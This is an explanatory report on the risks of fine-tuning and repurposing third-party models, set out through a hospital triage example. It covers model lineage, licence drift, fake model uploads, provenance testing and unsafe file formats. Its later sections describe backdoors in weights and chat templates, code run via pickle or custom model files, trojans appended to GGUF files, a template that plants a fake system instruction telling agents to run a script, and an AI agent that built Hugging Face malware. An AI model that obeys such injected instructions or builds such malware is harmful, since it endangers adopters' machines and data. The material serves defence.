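# Risks of fine-tuning and repurposing third-party pre-trained models

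## Pre-trained models, fine-tuning and off-label use

A pre-trained model is a machine learning model that one party has trained, usually on a large and general body of data, and that other parties adapt to their own tasks. Adapting it is a form of transfer learning, which means reusing what a model learned on one task or dataset for another. The provider is whoever trained or published the model, the source model is the model the provider supplies, and the adopter is the organisation that adapts and uses it.

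Adopters build on pre-trained models because it is cheap and tends to give better results than training from scratch. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites an image-recognition network whose accuracy on a standard set of small photographs rose from 94% to 98% with pre-training. In the early years of machine learning, by contrast, a single organisation, often a single researcher, did everything from collecting the data to testing the result. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces the change through public datasets, then outsourced labelling and training, and finally the general-purpose language models that spread after 2022, which a business could adapt without paying to train one.

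Much of the sharing of pre-trained models now happens on Hugging Face, the main model hub (a public site for uploading and downloading models). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy the company and said it had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, including people at over 200,000 companies.

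### What pre-training produces, and four ways to adapt it

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, determine what the network does. During pre-training, which sets the weights, a language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After many repetitions, the provider has a file of perhaps several billion numbers. A model is open-weight if the provider publishes this file for anyone to download, run and alter. The file does not list the documents used in training, and nobody can tell what a single weight is for by looking at it.

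The network can be divided into two parts. All the layers but the last turn an input into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer, called the head, weighs those features to give an answer. An adopter can use both parts unchanged, replace the head, retrain everything, or add a small component alongside the network.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The adopter writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model processes them together with each input. The model therefore keeps everything the provider trained into it, whether deliberately or by accident.

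In linear probing, the adopter trains a new last layer and leaves the model's features unchanged. If the model condenses a text into 4,096 features and the adopter wants three categories, the new layer has 12,288 weights, compared with billions in the rest of the model.

Full fine-tuning continues training all of the provider's weights on the adopter's data. It works best on data like the adopter's and can do worse on other data. Kumar and colleagues compared it with linear probing on ten image benchmarks that included test images unlike the training images, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. On test images similar to the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On the dissimilar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat full fine-tuning by about one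 point on similar images and ten points on dissimilar ones.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the adopter trains while the source model's own weights stay fixed. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out the hypothesis behind it, that the change fine-tuning makes to a large table of weights is simple enough to write as the product of two thin tables. If the original table is W and the thin ones are P and Q, the model computes with W + PQ, up to a scaling factor, and training changes only P and Q. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (P has eight columns and Q eight rows) trains 65,536. The adopter can ship the adapter as a separate file or permanently add PQ into W, in which case the resulting file doesn't show that the two were ever separate.

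The accuracy lost by using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning varies with the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects earlier comparisons, which range from parity on GPT-3, with 10,000 times fewer trained weights, to an average shortfall of about two points across more than 100 tasks on a smaller model. Adapters usually preserve more of what the model had already learned. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, an older language model, learned several tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA, although LoRA's final average was five points lower. However, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also reports work in which the new directions that LoRA added to the weights caused forgetting.

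An adopter can change a model's weights without possessing them. In hosted fine-tuning, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it, the provider supplies the model and the computers, and the adopter contributes its data and knowledge of the field.

### A hospital and its suppliers

In an invented example, a hospital receives several hundred referral letters a day from family doctors, and nurses sort them into emergency, urgent and routine. To save time, the hospital decides to use an open-weight language model from a model hub. The provider built the model as a general chat assistant and tested it on exam questions and programming. The hospital downloads a compressed copy that a volunteer account has re-published, because it fits on the hospital's one server. The hospital trains a LoRA adapter on 20,000 past letters, each labelled with the urgency a nurse gave it,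 and tests the result on 2,000 letters it held back. The model's labels match the nurses' on 94% of these, and the hospital starts using it.

At least six parties had a hand in this, and none of them saw the whole.

| Party | What it contributes | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Text, images, labels | Their own data | Which models learned from it |
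| Provider | The source model | Training data, training runs, its own tests | Who uses an open-weight model, and for what |
| Re-publisher | Compressed, merged or fine-tuned copies | The weights it started from | The provider's training data |
| Hub | Storage and downloads | Files, accounts, download counts | How the weights came about; private use |
| Adopter | Its own data and the task | The files, their documentation, its own tests | Pre-training data; who handled the weights earlier |
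| User | The inputs | The outputs | Often, that there is a source model at all |

The roles overlap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) prefer to speak of a network, since one company may supply computing, train models and sell applications. They note that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system together. Hosted fine-tuning also changes one line of the table, because the adopter's data passes through the provider's systems.

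Hopkins and colleagues describe the arrangement as a graph in which models and datasets are points, and an arrow links two points when one was used to make the other. Whoever makes a component typically knows its direct inputs, sometimes the inputs to those, and seldom anything further back, so some links may be unknown to everyone downstream. If the provider had trained on a public collection of medical letters and the hospital used the same collection for testing, the test would overstate the model's performance and the hospital would have no reason to suspect it. The hospital also cannot check by taking the finished model apart, because training blends the contributions of the model's inputs, and models with different histories can behave the same way.

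Re-publishers are the least familiar of these parties, but they are important. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that re-publishes other people's models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second with 9.6%. Much of re-publishers' work is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on smaller machines. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM language model. Of the eighteen made directly from it, thirteen were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes.

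Longpre and colleagues also found that models that disclosed their available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The hub's own records are also incomplete. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) relies on a tag that names each model's parent to count derivatives, and a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines can appear as one download. Subject to those limits, the report's figures show that many adopters start from the same models. By February 2026, 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations were based on the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. A flaw in one such family could reach thousands of adopters who have no dealings with each other.

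### Off-label use

Off-label use is the use of a model for a purpose, population or setting that its provider did not intend or test. The hospital's use of its model to sort referral letters is off-label because the provider did not test the model on them.

The term "off-label" comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, and the label lists them. The agency's guide for patients, *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, describes three kinds of off-label use: treating a different disease, giving the drug in a different way (such as a solution instead of a capsule) and giving a different dose. Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs in all these ways, and they often have good reason to, for example when no approved drug exists or the patient has already tried them all. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains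 that a use is off-label because nobody has presented or evaluated substantial evidence for it, so the treatment may be good or useless. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites a 2001 survey of US doctors in which 21% of prescriptions for the drugs studied were off-label. According to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, 73% of off-label prescriptions had no scientific evidence behind them.

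The comparison with off-label prescribing holds on the main point, that evidence for one use does not by itself carry over to another. It fits less well in two respects. First, a regulator has reviewed a drug's label, while a downloaded model often comes with only what its provider chose to write, and the provider of a general-purpose model may not specify any particular use. Second, a doctor who prescribes off-label gives the patient the same molecule that the manufacturer tested, whereas the hospital has altered the model.

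Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* asks how anyone can fine-tune a general-purpose system for a medical task and then make claims about its safety under European device law, under which a maker is expected to define a device's purpose first and manage risk on that basis. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* argues that regulators already deal with drugs and devices used beyond their intended purpose, and should learn from that experience. This second argument is persuasive about clinicians who depart from a product's instructions, but weaker about products that have been altered, because off-label prescribing offers no close precedent for them.

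### Security, bias and validity

The hospital's model could fail its patients in three quite different ways.

The failure may be a security problem. Someone who handled the weights before the hospital did, perhaps the volunteer who compressed them, could have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose and that can survive fine-tuning. Letters that met the condition would go to the top or bottom of the queue, and all the others would be ranked correctly.

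Bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the provider collected text in which writers often attributed women's chest pain to anxiety. The model might then rank a letter about a woman below the same letter about a man, even after fine-tuning on hospital letters that show no such pattern.

A failure of validity means that the model does not measure what the hospital believes it measures. The labels record what nurses decided, not quite how ill the patients were. The model may also have learned to treat long letters as more urgent. If so, when a new clinic starts sending short letters from a template, its emergency patients will wait longer than they should. The 94% figure was correct, but it was measured on different letters.

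As early as 2022, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a branch of ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, warned in a paper that adopters frequently take pre-trained models from open repositories, exposing themselves to tampering. The center said a proper assessment requires deep knowledge of where a model came from, how and on what data its makers trained it, and who had access to it. The hospital lacks most of this information. The paper covered hostile actors but not bias or fitness for a new purpose. The center also considered existing methods of managing supply chain risk adequate, with only some adjustment needed in how people applied them.

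The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was less confident a year later. Appendix B of *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, lists third-party AI, transfer learning and off-label use among the risks that existing guidance was unable to consider. According to the same appendix, pre-trained models have advanced research and improved accuracy and resilience, but they can also increase statistical uncertainty and cause problems with bias management, scientific validity and reproducibility. The appendix gives no measurements of these effects and does not define "off-label use". The framework's direct instruction on pre-trained models is a single line asking organisations to monitor them as part of regular maintenance. A notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that a revised version is in progress.

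### Why fine-tuning leaves much of a model as it was

Even extensive training on good data may not remove the properties a model inherits from its source model. A very small model is enough to show why.

Take a classifier with two features. Its score for an input x = (x₁, x₂) is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training compares p with the right answer y, which is 1 or 0, and moves the weights so as to reduce the error. For the usual measure of error each step is

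change in w = −η (p − y) x

where η is the step size. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, draw the consequence. The part in brackets is a single number, so every step is a multiple of the training input, and a feature that is zero in the input adds nothing to the step. Another measure of error would change the number and leave the rest of the argument alone, provided the error depends on the weights only through the score.

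Suppose the source model has weights (2, 3) and a high score means "urgent". The first feature runs from −1 for reassuring wording to +1 for alarming wording. The second marks something that never occurs in the hospital's archive, so it is zero in all 20,000 training letters. A nurse marked one of these letters, with features (1, 0), as not urgent. The model gives it a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so with a step size of 1 the weights move by −0.88 × (1, 0), to about (1.12, 3). Further letters push the first weight up and down until it settles at, say, 1. The second weight stays at 3 throughout training because its feature is always zero.

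Suppose the model receives a reassuring letter, (−1, 0). Its score is −1, and its probability of being urgent is 0.27. An otherwise identical letter that contains the second feature, (−1, 1), scores −1 + 3 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The hospital's test could not have caught this because the letters it held back came from the same archive, and the second feature was zero in those too. The model would have scored 94% on the test whether the second weight was 3, 0 or −50.

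Features that do occur in the new data can also keep part of their old weighting. If the two features always appeared in equal amounts, each step would add the same quantity to both weights, and the gap of 1 between them would remain. In general, training cannot change the model's response along any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. With n examples and d features, where n < d, there are at least d − n independent directions of this kind.

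In practice, many training recipes include weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step, so unused weights shrink. At a factor of 0.999, a weight of 3 falls to about 1.1 in 1,000 steps. But fine-tuning usually takes small steps, which weakens the decay. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, plausible values for a language model, the factor is 0.9999998, and the weight falls only to 2.994 after 10,000 steps. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight separately. If a feature is always zero, this rescaling still leaves its weight unchanged, but the more general claim about directions no longer holds.

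Depth is the more serious complication, since in a deep network the same weights affect many features at once. Kumar and colleagues analysed the mildest case, a network of two linear layers. As in the small example, the first layer's features do not change in directions that the new data lacks. The head does change, however, and it applies to every input. Suppose the first layer starts at (2, 3) with a head that multiplies by 1, and fine-tuning takes them to (1, 3) and 1.5. The second feature now adds 4.5 to the score instead of 3, although its own weight did not change and no training letter contained it. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen an inherited behaviour. Kumar and colleagues proved that this mismatch between changed and unchanged features raises the error on unfamiliar inputs. In their deep image networks, fine-tuning altered the features of familiar pictures more than those of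 unfamiliar ones, as the theory predicts.

Studies disagree on how many of a large language model's weights change during fine-tuning, and the count alone does not establish how much of the pre-trained model survives. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked examples, left 6–15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which trains on scored attempts, left 68.5–96% unchanged. *TopoTuner* (2026) counted only changes larger than a millionth and found that full fine-tuning on school mathematics changed 15–31% of the weights in three models. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of the weights accounted for more than 70% of the total change. In the reinforcement-learning runs of *What Broke & Why* (2026), no weight moved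 by as much as 1% of the typical spread of the original weights, and LoRA moved them about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

Much of the disagreement is about which weights count as changed. That doesn't determine how the model behaves, since a tiny change to every weight can alter an answer, while a large change to a few can leave existing behaviour intact. The linear result is therefore only a guide for deep networks, though image experiments in which Salman and colleagues saw biases persist after full fine-tuning are consistent with it. The hospital can still use it to decide where to look for inherited faults. They are more likely to appear on letters that were not in its archive, because fine-tuning had the most chance to correct the model on the letters that were.

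## Finding out where a model came from

Before the hospital can look for inherited faults, it needs to establish its model's lineage. The lineage is the record of which models and datasets went into the model and who handled it at each step.

| What to find out | Where to look | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source model and exact version | Parent tag on the hub, model card, configuration files | Known faults in the source model may apply to the copy |
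| Every publisher in between | Account page and upload history of each ancestor | Any of them could have altered the weights |
| Training data | Provider's technical report, dataset tags | Bias, and overlap with the adopter's test data |
| Training method | Model card, technical report | Some methods change a model far more than others |
| Safety tests | Model card, technical report | The tests may cover the parent and not this version |
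| Intended use | Model card, licence | The planned use may be off-label |
| Licence | Licence file of the model and of each ancestor | The planned use may be forbidden |

### How much is missing

Most of this information, if it exists, is in the model card, a page on which the publisher describes the model's intended use, performance and limitations. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) counted how often the cards of fine-tuned models contain it. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small language models, made by Meta, DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba, and kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to check whether each card documented the task, the method, the training dataset, and any safety measures or intentions. They repeated the process for two larger models.

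| Source models | Cards kept | Task | Method | Dataset | Safety | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 1,298 | 82% | 82% | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2,322 | 81% | 90% | 35% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 114 | 89% | 92% | 50% | 11% | 4% |

These figures probably make the hub look better than it is, because the keyword filter had already removed more than half of the small models' derivatives. A "yes" on safety also gives little assurance. One model counted as having a safety note is a version of Llama whose maker deliberately removed its refusals, and the note mentions the removal.

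Outside this sample, many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, with a median length of 238 words. On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marks automatically generated text. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher for documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

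Training data is the hardest item to trace. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started with 152,246 models, nearly all of which had at least one "like" from a user. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for a model's ancestors. That is close to Han and Takahashi's 28%, although the two groups studied different models using different methods.

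Adopters can still find some of the missing information by hand. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to research 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including what each was derived from. An adopter with only one model to check can reasonably put the same effort into it.

### Licences that change along the way

A derivative often carries a different licence from its parent, which researchers call licence drift. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. The researchers then ordered the 20 most common licences to best fit the changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence in this order to a later one. Commercial and restrictive licences were mostly at the start and permissive ones towards the end.

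Some of these licence changes may be legitimate, but others look doubtful. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too, yet derivatives of Gemma models most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contain no such terms. Licence restrictions also disappear when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms in 35.5% of the steps from model to application.

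A model's licence label may be correct even though the files the licence requires are missing. Permissive licences let people reuse a work on condition that they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences. They found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. They argue that without those files, the licence may not cover later users. The risk is greater for a company that sells a product containing the model than for a hospital that runs it on its own server, since the conditions mainly concern redistribution. Both should also read the licences of the models it was built from, because the publisher of a derived model cannot grant rights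 it does not hold.

### Impersonated models

Some publishers leave out information about their models, and others lie about who they are. A model card doesn't protect against such lies because anyone can copy one.

In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a fake version of Privacy Filter, OpenAI's open-weight model for finding and removing personal details in text. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake copied the real model card almost word for word and recorded more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. It also contained a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The genuine model's address began with "openai" and the fake's with "Open-OSS" (The Hacker News, 2026), a difference a hurried user could easily miss.

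In a campaign that began in September 2026, attackers on Hugging Face imitated small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days, and a copy of the main fake was still available under another name when the article was published. Pluto Security cautioned that download counts do not show how many servers were infected.

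The security company JFrog traced a fake fine-tune of Llama 3.2, published in November, to an AI agent, as ThreatRoundup reported in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, uploaded another fake, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

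As these fake models show, a high download count and a clean scan are not enough to establish that a model is genuine and safe. Two simple checks would have caught several of them: following a link to the model from the provider's own website instead of searching the hub, and looking at the list of files before downloading. The file list would have shown that Pluto's most popular fake and both fakes in JFrog's account had no weights.

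If a provider deletes or renames its account after an adopter has downloaded a model, somebody else may be able to register the old name. A program that fetches the model by name would then silently fetch the new owner's files. An adopter can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the files, or by recording the identifier of the exact version and fetching only that version.

### What signatures and bills of materials prove

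A cryptographic signature solves part of the impersonation problem. The publisher uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of each file, which changes if even one weight changes. The publisher then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check both the list and the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a model-signing project that applies this method to all of a model's files together.

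A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed these files and that they have not changed since. It does not show that the model is safe, that its card is accurate or that the signer is honest. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models could have signed them with their own key. An adopter therefore has to get the provider's public key, or the identity attached to it, from a source the impostor does not control.

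A signature on a model also does not cover altered versions of it. Compressing a model changes its weights, so the provider's signature on the original does not cover the volunteer's compressed copy, which the hospital downloaded. The volunteer could sign that copy, but the hospital would learn only that the volunteer had made it.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, including its models and datasets. Two software standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. SPDX can represent datasets, models and the relations between them, while CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence obligations. An organisation that keeps such lists can quickly find every system that depends on a particular source model. But a bill of materials contains only what somebody entered. If the volunteer's card names the wrong parent and the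 hospital copies the name into its list, the list will repeat the error.

Jewitt and colleagues similarly criticise these formats for assuming that licence information exists and is reliable. Their audit shows that most publishers could put little in a bill of materials. It looked only for licence, notice, copyright and README files, so it does not show how many models come with a bill of materials or a signature. For now, adopters will usually have to compile the bill of materials themselves.

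### A product with an undisclosed source model

Buyers of a finished AI product still need to ask which model it was built on. In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming a source model. The Decoder's report on the launch, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), was updated on 21 March to identify the base as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer had noticed an internal name containing "Kimi K2.5" in a response from Cursor's servers and posted it online, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

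The name alone would have been weak evidence, because whoever runs a service can label its models as they please, but Cursor confirmed where the model came from. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. That share is relevant to how much credit Cursor deserves, but it is a poor guide to what the model inherited, since even long training can leave much of a source model's behaviour in place.

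The omission also raised the question of whether Cursor had complied with Kimi K2.5's licence, which requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI, so the episode is better evidence of poor disclosure than of a breach. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have named the base model. Cursor did disclose the base model and training recipe for the next version, Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that version's additional training data as undisclosed.

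### Testing whether one model derives from another

When nobody will confirm which model another was built from, statistical tests can sometimes establish it. These tests work because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the original model unchanged.

The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only the models' outputs. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, then counts how often the suspect's output matches each of the others. The tester then checks whether the suspect matches the supposed parent significantly more often than it matches the closest unrelated model. A fixed threshold for agreement would be unreliable, because unrelated models sometimes give the same answer and heavy fine-tuning reduces agreement with the true parent.

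Suppose the hospital gives its compressed copy 1,000 prompts and compares the first word of each answer with the first word other models produce. The copy matches the provider's original 900 times and the closest unrelated model 400 times. Chance typically moves such counts by 10 to 15, so a gap of 500 is decisive. If the copy had been heavily fine-tuned, the counts might be 430 and 400. If we treat the counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 22, so a gap of 30 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates, the gap would be 300 and the standard error about 70, which is again strong evidence. The hospital needs a stricter threshold when it compares the copy against several unrelated models, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

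*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another by using the order of the source model's training data. Later examples partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones, so a derivative's behaviour should correlate with that order, while an independent model's should not. A provider can use the test to catch an undisclosed derivative without having planted anything in the source model beforehand. An adopter usually can't use it, because it requires the order of the training data.

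An adopter who has the weights of two models can compare them directly. Han and Takahashi compared Meta's small Llama 3.2 chat model with eight of its relatives at one layer. Five differed from the chat model by 0.9% to 3.8%. Meta's raw base model, which had not yet had the chat model's further training, differed by 18.3%, as did two third-party fine-tunes. The matching figures suggest that the two fine-tunes came from the base model rather than the chat model. An adopter who assumed they came from the chat model would wrongly credit them with safety training that the base model never had.

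All these tests would miss a backdoor planted in a copy of a model. The copy would behave like the original on almost every prompt, and its weights might differ only slightly, so the tests would correctly identify it as a descendant. Similarity alone also can't establish which of two models came first, or rule out that both descend from a third.

### A lineage record for the hospital

If the hospital had kept a lineage record before putting its model into use, it might have looked like this.

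| Item | What the hospital found | Basis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | A named version of the provider's chat model | Volunteer's tag, unconfirmed | Stop |
| Publishers in between | One volunteer account, owner unknown | Hub account page | Stop |
| Files | No signature; hospital has recorded its own fingerprints | Hospital's check | Continue |
| Compression | Tool named, settings not given | Volunteer's card | Continue |
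| Training data | "Public web text", no list | Provider's report | Continue, with limits on testing |
| Safety tests | Original tested, compressed copy not | Provider's report | No use on patients until tested |
| Intended use | General chat assistant | Provider's card | Treat as off-label and validate |
| Licence | Volunteer's label is Apache 2.0; provider's own licence restricts some uses | Both pages | Stop |
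| Fine-tuning | LoRA adapter, 20,000 letters with nurses' labels | Hospital's records | Complete |

The hospital should not proceed until it has closed three gaps, all of which come from using the volunteer's copy. It can close the first two by downloading the original from the provider's verified account and running the compression itself, perhaps on a larger, borrowed machine. A derivation test would be a poor substitute because it could confirm the parent model but would not show whether the volunteer had tampered with the weights. The hospital must then read the provider's licence. If the terms forbid medical use, the hospital needs either permission or another model, even if this one tests well.

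The missing list of training data is also a serious gap, but rejecting every model without one would exclude roughly three-quarters of the models in the surveys above. The hospital can reduce the damage by testing the model on letters written after the provider released it, since those letters cannot have been in its training data.

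## Opening a model file without running hostile code

A model's files can be unsafe to open even when you know where the model came from. A model on a hub is a folder that contains the weights and usually configuration files, a vocabulary and a chat template, which is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. It may also contain Python programs. If the loading software executes any of these files as code, that code runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model. On the hospital's server, those permissions could include access to 20,000 referral letters.

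### How loading a model can run a program

Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One kind of instruction calls a function by name, so a file can call the function that runs system commands. This happens while the file loads, before the model receives any input. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, has refused by default to run arbitrary functions from a pickle file. Adopters who use an older version or turn off that default lack this protection.

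Custom model code is a more common problem in newer models. When the standard libraries don't support a model's design, the provider ships Python files that define it. If the adopter turns on the "trust remote code" setting, the library runs these files before it reads any weights, so a safe weight format doesn't protect against them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face need this setting. They also cite a survey of five platforms that counted more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates that code from the rest of the machine.

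Leaving the setting off works only if the library enforces it. In July 2026, Zafran Security described three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one flaw, the check overlooked a file that the loader then ran. Another let an attacker change the configuration in the 0.3 seconds between two requests, but only during a first download. The third had several variants, one of which bypassed the check when the adopter loaded a copy already on disk.

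Hugging Face had fixed the identified flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, so only adopters who had not updated were still at risk in July. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and the company's security team acknowledged it. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported a Hugging Face flaw that let malicious models run code.

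The least obvious way for a model file to run hostile code is through its chat template. Before every reply, the chat software passes the conversation through this template, which marks who said what and adds any standing instructions. Templates are small programs written in the Jinja2 language, and a malicious one may try to break out of the template engine and run commands on the machine. The transformers library blocks this by rendering templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but some servers render them without one.

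A template can also do harm without breaking out of anything, by adding text that the user never sees. For example, one in the hospital's model could add an instruction to rank every letter from one clinic as routine. This would be a backdoor triggered by the clinic's name, even though nobody had changed the weights. According to a conference abstract from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, an attacker only needs to redistribute one modified file.

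### What pickle, safetensors and GGUF files can contain

Two newer formats store weights without code that runs when the file is loaded. Safetensors is common for models that adopters intend to fine-tune, and GGUF is the usual format for compressed models that organisations run on their own machines.

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that run on loading | Yes | No | No |
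| Extra data after the weights | Possible | No, the loader rejects the file | Possible |
| Chat template | Separate file | Separate file | Inside the file |
| Custom Python code | Separate files | Separate files | The usual programs ignore it |
| Backdoor in the weights | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The second row matters because programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read a GGUF file's tensors (tables of weights) from the positions listed in its header and ignore everything else, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. An attacker can therefore append a program after the last tensor, and the model will load and answer as before. By contrast, the safetensors loader refuses a file unless its declared tensors fill it exactly.

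Appended data cannot run on its own, so the attacker also needs something to extract and run it. The same is true of malware hidden in the last digits of the weights, a method that researchers demonstrated in 2021.

### The Malspark scan of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who works on the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It found five malicious models, all GGUF, from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

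The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k, which uploaded two "uncensored" models on 22 and 24 November. The label means that somebody has removed a model's refusals. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced both with versions that made the models begin every reply with a command. If a user ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could then let an attacker control the machine, steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

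Merely loading the file did not start the trojan. People who downloaded the models before 26 November got the trojan but not the template that would activate it. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, presumably for later use.

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents, which can run commands. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

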